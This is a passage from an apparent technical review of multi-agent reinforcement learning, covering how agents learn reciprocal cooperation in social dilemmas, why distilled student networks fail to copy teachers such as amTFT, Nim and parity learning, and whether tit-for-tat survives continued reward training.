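They then used supervised learning to train a recurrent network to estimate a player's cooperativeness from a sequence of pictures. The training set had 4,000 sequences for each of several lengths between 40 and 70 steps. All the sequences came from full cooperators or full defectors, yet the network's output also rose almost linearly with w for the mixtures. This relation depended on the observing agent's own policy, so the agent corrected the output with a line fitted for the policy it was playing.

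A written rule has the agent smooth its recent values of these estimates and play a policy slightly more cooperative than the result. This extra cooperation lets two defectors gradually reach cooperation. If each detected the other's level of cooperation perfectly and added 0.05 every time, they would reach full cooperation after 20 updates. In the experiments, pairs of these agents reached full cooperation from all four combinations of cooperative and defecting starts. When an opponent alternated between cooperating and defecting, the agent earned more than a constant cooperator would have, though it reacted too late if the opponent switched quickly.

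Wang and colleagues provide good evidence that a recurrent network can judge a partner over dozens of steps. However, judging a partner is easier in Fruit Gathering than in Harvest. Apples in Fruit Gathering return after 40 steps no matter how many are left, so players do not need to harvest with restraint, and the main sign of defection is frequent use of the beam.

Badjatiya, Sarkar and colleagues (2020), in *Inducing Cooperative behaviour in Sequential-Social dilemmas through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to policy distillation. They had untrained networks play Coins on a 3 × 3 board and saved the last three states before each reward. Another network learned to predict the rewards and the coin's colour from these states. A clustering program then used that network's internal activity to sort the sequences into two groups, which turned out to be cooperative and selfish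 pick-ups. For each group, the researchers trained a network, which they call an oracle, to predict the action taken in each state. On a board without an opponent, a player following the cooperative oracle picked up 8.4% of the other colour's coins, while a player following the selfish oracle picked up 99.4%.

Supervised imitation can therefore teach a network either behaviour, even from random play that a program has sorted by outcome. The oracles act on the current state alone, and another policy learns from reward which oracle to follow at each step. That policy's training includes a "status-quo loss", calculated as if the last moves would repeat for up to ten more steps. With the discount factor of 0.96, a player who loses 3 points by being exploited would lose about 25 over ten repetitions.

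Two such agents almost always took only their own coins. But an agent trained with a partner that always cooperated learned to always defect, which tit-for-tat would never do with such a partner. The agents had learned to cooperate with each other, but Badjatiya and colleagues did not show that they reciprocate within a game.

### Melting Pot's conditional cooperators

Melting Pot tests agents by having them play with "background" players they did not meet in training, and *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) does the same. Some background players in the first version are conditional cooperators. In Clean Up, seven players collect apples that grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river. One background player cleans as long as at least one other player does, and another requires at least two others. In a spatial version of the prisoner's dilemma, some background players cooperate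 until partners have defected on them twice, then try to defect on everyone for the rest of the game.

The designers built such a player for Clean Up and call it a "puppet", because a short script controls a trained network. The network has the same basic structure as the other agents, with convolutional layers for the picture and 128 recurrent units, but it also receives a goal as input. During training, the goal changes at random intervals, and the network is rewarded for following the current one. During play, the script selects the goal with statements of the form "if this event happens, activate that behaviour".

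A single recurrent network can thus switch between behaviours in the middle of a game. It does not have to recognise when to switch, because the script reads events directly from the game's software, which may include cleaning that the player cannot see. A student that receives only the player's picture might therefore be unable to copy the conditional cooperator, however large its network.

Melting Pot's Harvest scenarios have no conditional cooperators. Some background players harvest greedily and use the beam often. Others are "good partners", trained with penalties for crossing an invisible line through the middle of a shared room. Each therefore keeps to one side and has a reason to preserve the apples there. These players harvest with restraint regardless of what their partner does.

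### Reciprocity inside the network

Eccles and colleagues trained agents that need no script during play. Their "innovators" learn from their own rewards alone. Their "imitators" also receive a penalty for behaving better or worse towards others than an innovator does:

−(N_imitator − N_innovator)².

N measures how considerate an agent's recent behaviour has been. In Harvest it is either the hand-written score based on neighbouring apples or a separate network's estimate of how the agent's actions affect another player's future rewards. N is used only in the training reward, so a trained imitator acts on its own observations and memory. Innovators and imitators have the same architecture, with 32 recurrent units.

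As usual in Harvest, five selfish players emptied the field sooner as they got better at collecting apples. On average, they took their apples only a tenth of the way through the game, compared with halfway if they had harvested evenly. A group of four imitators and one innovator also overharvested for a time during training, but then learned to harvest more slowly and collected more apples in total. The selfish players had the same architecture, so a lack of capacity for restraint does not explain their overharvesting.

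Whether the imitators had learned to reciprocate is less certain. In a game much like Clean Up, Eccles and colleagues trained a model to predict every player's actions and used its internal activity to measure how strongly one player influenced another. With the hand-written version of N, the innovator's influence on the imitators was 0.97 and their influence on the innovator was 0.30. With the learned version, the figures were 0.35 and 0.21. Among selfish players, the influence was 0.27. The imitators evidently responded to the innovator, especially with the hand-written version. But imitators that simply followed the innovator to the river would also produce this result, even if they never retaliated or forgave. A better test would be to force the innovator to stop cleaning for a while and then start again.

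In Coins, the imitators produced more cooperation than selfish players, but less than amTFT, which achieved nearly perfect cooperation. Eccles and colleagues suspect that partners learn more effectively from amTFT because it responds so clearly to defection.

The table compares where each system keeps the parts of its strategy.

| System | Cooperative and selfish behaviour | Judgement of the partner | Decision to switch |
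|---|---|---|---|
| Lerer and Peysakhovich | Two trained policies | Simulated continuations | Written rule |
| Wang and colleagues | Mixture of two trained policies | Separate recurrent network | Written rule |
| Badjatiya and colleagues | Two networks trained by imitation | No separate part | Policy learned by reward |
| *Melting Pot*, puppet in Clean Up | One recurrent network with a goal as input | Events from the game's software | Written script |
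| Eccles and colleagues | One recurrent network | Same network | Same network |

Networks can produce cooperative and selfish behaviour in these games, and with suitable training they can also judge a partner. The written rules add a running total, a threshold and a countdown, which look simple by comparison. A single recurrent network of moderate size could probably do all of this, but the imitators are the only evidence here from a single network, and nobody specified in advance what they should do after a defection. A copy of amTFT, by contrast, could be checked against its rule at every step.

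### Copying a composite agent into one network

Coins is a good place to start because amTFT has cooperated there and the selfish recurrent network of Eccles and colleagues failed to. That network would be the student. Their version of Coins differs slightly from the original, so the experimenter would first have to retrain amTFT's two policies in that version and check that the complete agent still cooperates.

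At each step, the student receives the same picture the selfish network did and is trained to match the action probabilities of whichever policy amTFT is following. It must not receive the running total, the countdown or a signal that punishment has begun, since it has to work these out itself. In Coins, each picture shows the whole board, so successive pictures show the partner's moves.

The teacher can also supply the correct actions for games that the student plays, as dataset aggregation requires. Its running total and countdown depend on the game's states and the partner's moves, not on whether the student acted as the teacher would have, so the experimenter can run amTFT's rule alongside the student's game and record the correct action at each step.

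As with tit-for-tat, peaceful games alone would not be enough data. Lerer and Peysakhovich had this problem when they tried to replace their simulations with a network that estimates Q. In Coins, a network with the same architecture as their policy network could do this, but only after they added training games in which one player mixed cooperative, selfish and random behaviour. Its estimates were good enough to maintain cooperation, though not as good as the simulations. The copy's training partners should also switch between these behaviours at random times. Some should steal slightly too little to trigger punishment, and others just enough. Some should stop stealing as soon as punishment starts while others carry on, so that the student learns to forgive when the countdown ends, not when the partner improves.

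The student needs to train on stretches of play at least as long as the time from a theft to the end of the punishment. With shorter stretches, training cannot directly connect the student's later mistakes with the theft it should have remembered. Random variation in the simulations can also make amTFT punish in one game but not in another with the same history. Using more simulations per step, or averaging the teacher's outputs over several runs, would make the training targets more consistent.

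Overall action agreement could be very misleading here, because amTFT's cooperative and punishing policies both head for a coin of the player's own colour. Suppose the two policies choose the same action in 70% of steps, and amTFT punishes in 10% of steps. If the policies agree equally often during punishment, a student that always cooperates will match 97% of the teacher's actions. The experimenter should therefore measure agreement in the steps where the two policies differ, separately for cooperation, punishment and the return to cooperation. The student's scores can also be checked against those of the retrained amTFT. In the original game, a copy that earned 68 points with itself instead of 63 would be suspect, because unconditional cooperators earn 68.

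If the copy fails, the experimenter can give the student the missing information one piece at a time. A student that succeeds when it is told whether to punish, as the puppet in Clean Up is, can represent both behaviours and has trouble only with deciding when to switch. If it also succeeds when it receives the latest debit but not the running total, it can remember and add up the debits, and its trouble is with judging the partner's moves.

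Harvest would need a new teacher. Eccles and colleagues note that amTFT is hard to use when the game is difficult to simulate, when cooperation requires players to take different roles, or when players can cooperate to many different degrees. A two-player version of Harvest would make the teacher easier to design. The teacher could combine a restrained policy with the neighbour-counting score and use the beam on a rival whose score stays low. It should count only the apples it sees the rival take, so that the student has the same evidence.

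The training games should include greedy rivals on full fields and restrained rivals on fields that the experimenter has thinned out. Otherwise the student could learn to punish whenever apples are scarce, which would match the teacher in most ordinary games without taking the rival's behaviour into account.

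## Why a failed copy does not prove a lack of capacity

A student may fail to copy a teacher such as amTFT even if its network is large enough to do so. In experiments with image classifiers, some students disagreed with their teachers on a fifth of all images, although their architecture could have matched the teachers perfectly.

### Students that could have matched their teachers

Stanton and colleagues trained a ResNet, an image network with shortcut connections between its layers, to sort small photographs into 100 classes. They then trained a second network, the student, with the same architecture to reproduce the output probabilities of the first, the teacher. The student would match the teacher perfectly if it had the same weights, so a lack of capacity cannot explain any mismatch.

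The 56-layer student gave the same top answer as its teacher on fewer than 80% of new photographs, even after the researchers added artificial images to the training set. More data brought the two closer on new photographs, but it also made it harder for the student to match the teacher on the training set. With 50,000 artificial images, the two agreed on 95% of the training images.

The researchers also tried many ways of altering the training images, using a teacher that combined five networks. With the best alteration, students agreed with the teacher on 86% of new photographs, compared with 84.5% for ordinary crops and flips. Students of a different teacher often agreed with this one nearly as well. In a test where student and teacher had the same architecture, combining rotations, vertical flips and colour changes cut agreement on the training images to 60%. Students trained this way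 still agreed with the teacher on new photographs more often than students trained with some milder alterations, who had matched it more closely in training. An experimenter who adds damaged fields and greedy rivals to a harvesting dataset may face the same trade-off, because varied situations show more of the teacher's strategy but are harder to fit.

Stanton and colleagues used a 20-layer network to find out why students could not match their teachers even on the training images. They replaced a type of layer that stores running statistics, so that a student with the same weights as its teacher would always give the same outputs. The student and teacher agreed on 79% of the training images after 300 passes through the data and on 83% after 5,000. Switching to Adam, another common training algorithm, reduced agreement.

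They then started the student partway between random weights and the teacher's final weights:

θ_start = λ θ_teacher + (1 − λ) θ_random.

Training still ended in a poor copy for λ up to 0.25, but agreement rose to nearly 100% at λ = 0.375 and above. The architecture and teacher were the same in all these runs, so the difference came from the starting point. Starting from the teacher's *initial* weights did not help, as those students agreed with the teacher on 77.1% of new photographs, compared with 77.2% for students with unrelated random weights.

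These figures probably overstate the difficulty of copying simple strategies. The 20-layer teacher classified only about 70% of new photographs correctly, and when it gives two classes similar probabilities, a small error in the student can change the top answer. Tit-for-tat doesn't have this problem because it always specifies one definite move. But copying can also be imperfect with text and only two classes. When Stanton and colleagues copied a recurrent network that classified film reviews as positive or negative, the student agreed with it on only 86% of reviews. A student that takes images of a harvesting field as input could have similar difficulty.

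### Small students and large teachers

Cho and Hariharan (2019), in *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, kept the student fixed and made the teacher larger. Beyond a certain size, better teachers produced worse students, which they attributed to the student's limited capacity. The table shows how often student and teacher gave different answers on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. Each teacher had as many layers as its student but was several times as wide.

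| Teacher's width relative to student's | 16 layers, training images | 16 layers, new images | 28 layers, training images | 28 layers, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.70% | 6.32% | 0.23% | 4.05% |
| 4 times | 1.69% | 6.52% | 0.25% | 4.53% |
| 6 times | 1.94% | 6.91% | 0.23% | 4.54% |
| 8 times | 1.69% | 7.01% | 0.31% | 4.81% |

Disagreement between student and teacher on new images rises with the teacher's width, but disagreement on the training images hardly changes. Cho and Hariharan take the rise as a sign that small students cannot mimic large teachers. However, a student short of capacity should have more trouble with the training images too. The pattern looks more like a shortage of data, where many possible students match the teacher on the training images but differ from it on others. This explanation is uncertain, because a student can match the teacher's top answers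 on training images just by learning the correct classes. Agreement on the full output probabilities would be a stricter test.

Their results on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, are also ambiguous. In the standard runs, the imitation loss was highest when the teacher had the same architecture as the student, so the student had enough capacity to copy it. When they stopped the imitation early, the loss increased with the teacher's size. However, this loss is a cross-entropy, which includes the teacher's own uncertainty, so its values are hard to compare between teachers.

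Cho and Hariharan also trained their students toward two goals at once, matching the teacher's probabilities and predicting the true classes. Stanton and colleagues used only the teacher's probabilities in their main experiments, and found that adding the true classes tends to make copies less faithful. A student trained on both may disagree with the teacher when the teacher is wrong because its loss rewards predicting the true class.

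Cho and Hariharan argue that a large teacher's solution lies outside the student's "solution space", and that the remedy is a teacher whose solution the student can reach. These claims differ because a solution can be within the student's capacity even if its training procedure can't find it. They stopped the teacher's training early and got better students, but if early stopping makes the teacher's outputs simpler, it would help whether the student was limited by its capacity or by its training.

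The two studies are compatible, because Cho and Hariharan's students were much smaller than their teachers and some may have lacked capacity. To test this, one could train the same student using only the outputs of a teacher its own size. Any remaining disagreement would show how much the procedure contributes. One could then return to the large teacher and widen the student. When Stanton and colleagues doubled the depth of students that copied combined networks, agreement on new photographs rose by only 2 to 3 percentage points, much less than they would expect if capacity were the main obstacle.

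Holmesbot's weak copy in Hanabi allows the same explanations, since nobody tried either comparison with it.

### When the teacher is at fault

A copy can also fail at its task because it has faithfully copied a flawed teacher. Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, study this in a mathematical model with a true rule t₀, a teacher t and a student s. All three are small networks that add up the outputs of their units, but the true rule depends on a hidden factor that the teacher lacks. The imitation error is half the average of (t − s)², and the true error is half the average of (t₀ − s)². The gap between them is

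true error − imitation error = ½ E[(t₀ − t)²] + E[(t₀ − t)(t − s)],

where E means the average over inputs. If the copy is perfect, t − s is zero and the gap equals the teacher's own error.

Hara and Hino prove that strengthening the hidden factor has no effect on how the student learns or how closely it matches the teacher, but always increases the true error. In their numerical results, the gap barely depends on the student's size, so a larger student would not help.

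In a noisy game, tit-for-tat can score poorly against itself even when the network has copied it perfectly. If the game flips 1% of moves at random, two perfect copies score the same on average as two copies that err on 1% of moves. An experimenter who looks only at the self-play score might blame the network for a weakness of tit-for-tat.

Hara and Hino suggest that a large imitation error together with a small gap points to a lack of capacity. They do not test whether failed training could explain the same result, because they call a result "capacity-limited" whenever both errors exceed chosen thresholds. Their simplified equations also prevent the student from learning the features specific to each of the teacher's units, so some imitation error remains even when the student has as many units as the teacher and could match it perfectly. They did not train any deep networks, so their diagnosis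 still needs testing in practice.

### Nim and parity

In the games considered so far, it is often unclear whether a network can represent the best strategy. In Nim, the best strategy is known exactly. Two players take turns removing one or more counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player can check for a winning move by writing the heap sizes in binary and counting the ones in each place. If every count is even, the player to move will lose against best play. Otherwise, that player can win by making every count even after each of their moves.

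With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, for example, the sizes in binary are 0001, 0011, 0101, 0111 and 1001. The ones place contains five ones, the eights place contains one, and the other two places contain two each. Removing the whole heap of 9 makes all the counts even. Checking whether the count in each place is even is a parity problem, which gradient descent can struggle to learn. Nim is an impartial game, meaning that both players always have the same moves available. Every finite impartial game in which the last player to move wins is equivalent to a Nim heap.

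In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained agents to play Nim against themselves, using a method modelled on AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go. A policy network suggests moves, a value network predicts the winner, and a search uses both to look ahead. The two networks shared a 128-unit LSTM, a recurrent network with gated memory cells, and learned from the results of their own searches and games.

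With five heaps, the value network correctly predicted the winner in about 90% of positions. Its accuracy was just above 60% with six heaps and, with seven, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The policy network was barely better than random with seven heaps. Even with five heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, it mistakenly gave a probability of 97.4% to removing eight counters from the largest heap. The only winning move is to remove seven, and the search failed to find it after more than four million simulations.

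Two control experiments on five heaps help narrow down the cause. In the first, replacing the networks with lookup tables roughly doubled the accuracy of the suggested moves, to about 80%, although the tables predicted the winner only about as well as the networks did. The self-play method can therefore find many correct moves on a board this small. The second kept the original networks but let each player take counters only from their own heaps, so the best strategy was to take one counter at a time. The networks learned this within ten rounds of training. This makes a basic fault in the board encoding or the code unlikely, but the new strategy is so simple that the comparison doesn't isolate parity as the cause of the failure.

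The experiments show that these networks learned Nim poorly from self-play. Zhou and Riis attribute the failure to a "representational bottleneck", but the controls do not prove this. A lookup table has more than enough capacity, but it is also much easier to train than a network, because changing one entry does not change the others. Zhou and Riis themselves cite networks with fixed weights that calculate parity perfectly.

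One can sketch a solution for the value network by hand. The LSTM reads the board as a row of ones for counters and zeros for missing counters, with a marker between heaps. Four memory cells could hold the current heap's count in binary. Four more could hold a running result for all heaps read so far, with a 1 in each binary place where an odd number of heaps have a 1. Another cell could signal the start of a new heap. Each counter adds 1 to the heap's count, which flips some of its binary digits, and flipping the same digits of the running result keeps it correct. LSTM gates can perform these flips, so 9 of the 128 cells would be enough to tell winning from losing positions. Choosing a move is harder because the network also has to remember the individual heaps. This sketch therefore does not settle whether the policy network had enough capacity.

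Noisy training data is a plausible alternative explanation. A player can lose from a winning position by playing badly, and the value network then learns the wrong answer for that position. *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023), a later paper by the same researchers, found that such wrong answers make it harder for networks to learn parity. That experiment used a simulated sequence of training data, not actual self-play, and its relevance to Nim is an inference. The claim that the difficulty extends to other impartial games is also an argument from theory.

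Giving the network more information can make the task easier. In *NIM*, an online demonstration, a network given only the current position tends to stay near chance, while one also given the previous position can learn from what changed. If every binary place in the previous position had an even number of 1s across the heaps, the change in one heap is enough to work out which places now have an odd number. But success with this extra input would not show that the original network could play Nim.

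Queen Mary University of London's *Søren Riis and Bei Zhou show AI's game-playing still has flaws* (2026) says that their research, published in the journal *Machine Learning*, shows that pattern learning is not enough for such games. The most direct test of that claim would be to train the same networks on the correct moves, but Zhou and Riis did not report doing this. If the networks could copy those moves, the problem would be self-play training, not the networks' capacity.

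### Fresh weights and used weights

The result of a copying experiment may also depend on what the student learned before. *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and Dabney, 2022) describes how a network may, after long training, fit new targets less well than a fresh network with the same architecture.

Training does not change the architecture's capacity, but the network becomes less able to reach other strategies from its current weights.

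A tiny network shows how this can happen. Let x be +1 if the opponent cooperated in the last round and −1 if it defected. A hidden unit computes h = max(0, wx + b), and the network cooperates with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(vh + c))).

With w = 1, b = 0, v = 9.2 and c = −4.6, the network plays tit-for-tat with 99% fidelity. Suppose earlier training has pushed b down to −2 while w is still 1. The hidden unit then outputs 0 whatever the opponent does. Small changes to w, b or v don't affect p, the probability of cooperating, so gradient descent can adjust only c. The network therefore cooperates with the same probability whether the opponent cooperated or defected, and its average distance from tit-for-tat stays at 0.5 if the two moves are equally common. A fresh network with b = 0 and any non-zero w would not have this problem, because its hidden unit responds to one of the two inputs.

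The strategy can be copied into fresh weights, to test whether imitation can learn it from the usual starting point, or into the failed agent's weights, to test whether that agent can still learn it. If only the fresh copy succeeds, the architecture can represent the strategy, and the earlier training has probably left the agent's weights hard to change. That may not be why the agent originally failed to cooperate, because its weights may have become hard to change only after it settled on defection.

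It is also possible that only the used weights produce a good copy. An agent that has harvested greedily for millions of steps may have learned to recognise apples and find its way around, which gives it a head start in copying a restrained harvester. This result would still show that the architecture can represent the strategy. A fair comparison gives both students the same data and number of training steps, with the learning rate tuned separately for each.

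### Checks after a failed copy

An argument that rules out all weights is the only conclusive evidence of incapacity. For a deterministic teacher, the experimenter can look for situations in which the student has received exactly the same inputs but the teacher acts differently. Let o be everything the student has received so far, D(o) how often that history occurs, and P(a | o) the share of those cases in which the teacher takes action a. Then for any weights,

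average distance from teacher ≥ Σ_o D(o) [1 − max_a P(a | o)].

If the right-hand side is greater than the permitted error ε, no network of any size can succeed with those inputs. This is a general form of the missing-input argument. If the right-hand side is zero, the inputs are sufficient, but the network may still be too small to use them. Linear programming can settle this for a single-layer network with two possible actions, by finding suitable weights or proving that none exist, but deeper networks rarely allow such a clear answer.

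If the student network plays the strategy with weights set by hand, it can represent the strategy, and the failed copy was a failure of training. The experimenter can then repeat Stanton and colleagues' test by starting the student at various distances from the known solution, to see how close it has to be for training to succeed. A partial solution can also help. In a copy of amTFT, for example, the experimenter could hand-set the weights that keep the running total and the countdown, and train only the rest. Failing to find a solution by hand is weak evidence that the network lacks the capacity, because people may overlook weights that work.

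Training students at many widths, from much narrower to much wider than the original, is more informative than training a single larger student. The data and inputs should stay the same, but each width needs its own learning rate and several random starts. If every student below a certain width fails on the training data and every student above it succeeds, limited capacity becomes a plausible explanation for the failures.

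Even a sharp threshold in width does not prove that narrower networks lack capacity, because wider networks are often easier to train. A further test is to use a successful wide student as the teacher for the original network. A good copy would prove that the original had enough capacity, but a poor one would add little evidence because this approach can fail for other reasons too. When Cho and Hariharan copied a large network into a medium one and then copied the medium one into a small one, the small network was no more accurate than when it learned directly from the large one.

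Training the student on every possible situation can rule out missing examples as the cause of its errors. A strategy that remembers one round has only four situations after the first move, and a 3 × 3 window in a harvesting game has 512 arrangements of apples. Nim has 3,840 positions with five heaps and 645,120 with seven, few enough to list with their correct moves. Zhou and Riis's network could therefore train on complete and error-free data. If it failed to learn the five-heap positions from many random initial weights, while a slightly wider network learned them reliably, that would be much better evidence of a lack of capacity than its poor results in self-play.

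## What happens when reinforcement learning continues from a cooperative start

Once a network plays a copied strategy, the experimenter can go back to the reward training that originally failed and see whether the network keeps cooperating. If it does, the original training probably failed because of where it started. If cooperation decays, that may be because the reward never favoured the strategy, which the experimenter can often check beforehand.

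### When tit-for-tat is a best reply to itself

The comparison for Sandholm and Crites's learners gave the value of three ways of playing against tit-for-tat. Steady cooperation, worth 3/(1 − γ), is at least as good as alternating between defection and cooperation if

3 / (1 − γ) ≥ 5 / (1 − γ²).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ² gives 3(1 + γ) ≥ 5, so γ must be at least 2/3. Permanent defection is worth 5 + γ/(1 − γ), and cooperation is at least as good if

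3 / (1 − γ) ≥ 5 + γ / (1 − γ).

Against tit-for-tat, steady cooperation is worth at least as much as permanent defection if 3 ≥ 5 − 4γ, which means γ must be at least 1/2. Alternating between defection and cooperation is worth more than steady cooperation when γ is below 2/3, so tit-for-tat is a best reply to itself only if γ is at least 2/3. At γ = 0.6, for example, steady cooperation is worth 7.5, permanent defection 6.5 and alternation about 7.8. If the game can also end after any round, these thresholds apply to γ multiplied by the probability of another round.

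An imperfect copy needs a higher discount factor. Suppose the copy makes the wrong move with probability e in every situation. A partner that always cooperates then earns 3(1 − e) per round on average. A partner that alternates earns 5 − 4e when it defects and 3e when it cooperates. Comparing two rounds of each, cooperation is at least as good if

3(1 − e)(1 + γ) ≥ 5 − 4e + 3eγ,

which simplifies to γ ≥ (2 − e) / (3 − 6e). The threshold is 0.68 for a copy with 1% errors and 0.79 for one with 10%. At 20% it reaches 1, so no discount factor below 1 makes steady cooperation the best reply.

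A known last round entirely removes the incentive to cooperate. Nobody can retaliate after the last round, so both players do best to defect in it. The second-last round then can't affect what follows, so defecting is best there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Against a fixed tit-for-tat player, the best reply in a game of 100 rounds is to cooperate 99 times and then defect, which earns 302 points instead of 300. Two learners could each discover this small gain and then start defecting earlier and earlier. A student that receives the whole history can count rounds to identify the final one, which is impossible from the previous round's moves alone.

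A harvesting game has no such formula, but the experimenter can train a fresh selfish learner in a group of frozen copies. If the learner earns more by stripping the field than by showing restraint, the reward does not favour the copied strategy. If the learner finds no greedy policy that earns more, that is weaker evidence that the reward does favour it, since the learner may have missed one.

### How retaliation fades between two cooperators

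Even with a high discount factor, the reward does little to preserve tit-for-tat's retaliation. Two perfect copies never defect on each other, so their games contain no examples of what to do after a defection. If each player defects by accident in 1% of rounds, only about one round in a hundred trains the response to defection.

When an accident happens, the reward can even discourage retaliation. Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat and has just defected by mistake. A learner that retaliates and then keeps playing tit-for-tat enters a cycle worth 5/(1 − γ²). Ignoring the mistake restores cooperation at once and is worth 3/(1 − γ). These are the same two values as before, so forgiving such a partner yields a higher return whenever γ is above 2/3. At γ = 0.95, forgiving is worth 60 and retaliating about 51.

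Some loss of retaliation does no harm. Suppose the learner always cooperates after cooperation and retaliates against a defection with probability r. A partner that defects once and then cooperates gains 2 points immediately and loses 3 points in the next round with probability r. Defecting therefore does not pay if

3γr ≥ 2, or r ≥ 2 / (3γ).

At γ = 0.95, r can fall from 100% to about 70% before the partner gains anything by defecting. Below that level, a partner that tries defection will earn more reward than it would by cooperating. The learner may then recover its retaliation, because defecting also earns more against a partner that keeps defecting. But it may instead learn to defect in every situation, and two agents that always defect get no practice in responding to cooperation. Scores can therefore stay stable for a long time and then suddenly collapse. Measuring the response to a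 forced defection throughout training would show the decline earlier.

How fast retaliation fades depends partly on how the network generalises from peaceful rounds. The single logistic unit from earlier cooperates with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(wx + b))). If the partner's defection is coded as x = 0 instead of −1, the unit plays tit-for-tat with 99% fidelity at b = −4.6 and w = 9.2. In a peaceful round x is 1, so an update that makes cooperation more likely raises w and b equally. Raising cooperation from 99% to 99.99% in this way adds about 2.3 to each, and the higher b cuts retaliation from 99% to 91%, even though the partner has never defected. With the original coding, equal changes to w and b cancel out after a defection, so retaliation stays at 99%.

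*Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) describes the same mechanism in single-player tasks. A network starts reward training with a useful skill but at first meets only situations that don't require it, and the updates made in those situations destroy the skill. In one example, a robot arm that can already pick up and place objects must first open a drawer, which it hasn't yet learned to do. By the time it learns, it has forgotten how to handle the objects. Retaliation is at similar risk when partners start out cooperative. Taiji and Ikegami's players decayed to defection after a related drift in their models of each other.

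### Barnett and Burden's pairs of learners

In *Oases of Cooperation*, Barnett and Burden (2022) gave agents a partly reciprocal start in the prisoner's dilemma and then trained them against each other. They used the usual payoffs and trained the agents with deep Q-networks (DQN), which estimate the future reward of each action, and with PPO, which adjusts the action probabilities directly. Games lasted 100 rounds unless stated otherwise, and in most runs the agents received the full history with the latest round first.

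To tell reciprocity from simple cooperation, the researchers measured how often each agent chose the same action as tit-for-tat on randomly sampled game histories. They call this measure tit-for-tat similarity. Agents that always cooperate, always defect or play randomly all score about 0.5, and an agent that always does the opposite of tit-for-tat scores 0. The researchers also recorded the share of sampled histories in which each agent cooperated.

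Testing on random histories matters here because constant defection can look like tit-for-tat in actual play. After joint training from random weights, pairs of DQN agents defected in every round, so each appeared to be copying the other's last move. The random histories showed that they defected regardless of what the other had done. Pairs of PPO agents defected in most rounds and did not learn tit-for-tat either.

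Letting games end at a random round between 1 and 100 did not help. The last-round problem partly remains, because no game lasts beyond round 100 and an agent with the full history can recognise that round. When agents saw only the previous round or the previous five, a few settings produced cooperation. One pair of PPO agents that saw a single round learned to cooperate at a learning rate of 0.000001 and a discount factor of 0.9. At ten times that learning rate, one agent learned tit-for-tat and the other learned to defect.

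Barnett and Burden also trained single agents against fixed opponents. Training against tit-for-tat itself worked poorly, since the agents often learned to always cooperate or always defect, with no correlation to tit-for-tat. They got better results with an opponent that plays tit-for-tat until a random round and then defects for the rest of the game. To do well against it, an agent has to cooperate at first and stop once the opponent starts defecting. The best agents reached a similarity of 0.85, but only at some settings. For PPO, the best combination of learning rate and discount factor was adjacent to one that produced no similarity at all.

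In the final experiment, pairs of agents trained with one of these two fixed opponents for 200 iterations and then with each other for another 200. Each phase lasted about 2,000 games for DQN and 8,000 for PPO.

| Algorithm | Opponent before joint training | Behaviour before joint training | Behaviour during joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | None (random weights) | – | Defects always |
| DQN | Tit-for-tat | Cooperates | Very quickly learns to defect always |
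| DQN | Tit-for-tat, then defection | Similarity around 0.8 | Similarity falls, defects more often than it cooperates, unstable |
| PPO | None (random weights) | – | Defects in most rounds |
| PPO | Tit-for-tat | Does not learn to cooperate always | Slightly more likely to cooperate than defect |
| PPO | Tit-for-tat, then defection | Similarity slightly higher than DQN's | Similarity falls quickly, cooperates in about 90% of random histories |

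Every agent in the joint runs had hidden layers of 1,024, 512, 256, 32 and 8 units, so the rows are comparable in architecture. The PPO agents in the earlier runs with a fixed opponent had only two hidden layers, of 124 and 16 units. The peak similarity of 0.85 comes from those earlier runs, so it does not describe the pairs that were later trained jointly.

The PPO pairs that trained with the changing opponent kept cooperating but lost most of their reciprocity. If an agent cooperates in 90% of random histories, and the partner has just defected in half of them, the agent can retaliate against at most 20% of defections, and its similarity to tit-for-tat is at most 0.6. At the γ of 0.96 used in training, a partner has reason to cooperate only if the agent retaliates against at least 69% of defections. So the partner would have earned more by defecting, but it had not learned to do so by the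 end of the run. We don't know whether cooperation would have lasted through longer training.

The decay in the DQN pairs is weak evidence that tit-for-tat is unstable, because the agents never played it accurately. A similarity of 0.8 means a wrong move in a fifth of the sampled histories. If those mistakes were evenly spread and effectively random, steady cooperation was not the best reply to such an agent at any discount factor, and the DQN agents' discount factor was only 0.8. Cooperation between two agents with 20% error rates would become unreliable within about five rounds, even without further training. The last round may also have been predictable, since the default games had a fixed length.

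DQN and PPO also ran with different learning rates and discount factors, so the difference in their results may not be due to the algorithms. More importantly, the agents learned their starting strategies from reward against a fixed opponent rather than by imitation. Supervised training on tit-for-tat's moves could give the same five-layer network a much closer copy, and continuing reinforcement learning from that copy would be a fairer test of whether tit-for-tat is stable under this training.

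### Pretraining in a one-shot game

In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, players cannot retaliate later, but they can cooperate conditionally if they know something about each other beforehand. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives each agent a single noisy number that indicates how different its policy is from the other's. An agent can then cooperate with similar agents and defect against others.

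A simple case shows why cooperating can be worthwhile. Cooperating gives the other player 3 points, and defecting gives oneself 1 point. Each agent sees the gap between the two agents' thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, and cooperates if this number is at most its own threshold. If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate. If one player lowers its threshold by a small amount δ, the gap also grows by δ, so that player defects with probability 2δ and the other with probability δ. On average, the first player gains 2δ points from its own defections and loses 3δ from the other's, so lowering its threshold leaves it worse off.

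In their experiments, Oesterheld and colleagues made cooperation and defection complicated enough that a network would be unlikely to find cooperation by chance. Each action was a mathematical function that the network had to approximate. Mutual cooperation gave each player a payoff of −1, and mutual defection gave each player −5.

Two networks were pretrained separately. Each was rewarded for the sum of two scores, one from a game with an exact copy of itself and one from a game with a randomly generated network. Cooperating raises the first score, because the copy cooperates too, and defecting raises the second. The two networks then took turns adjusting their weights by gradient steps, each to raise its own payoff while the other's weights stayed fixed.

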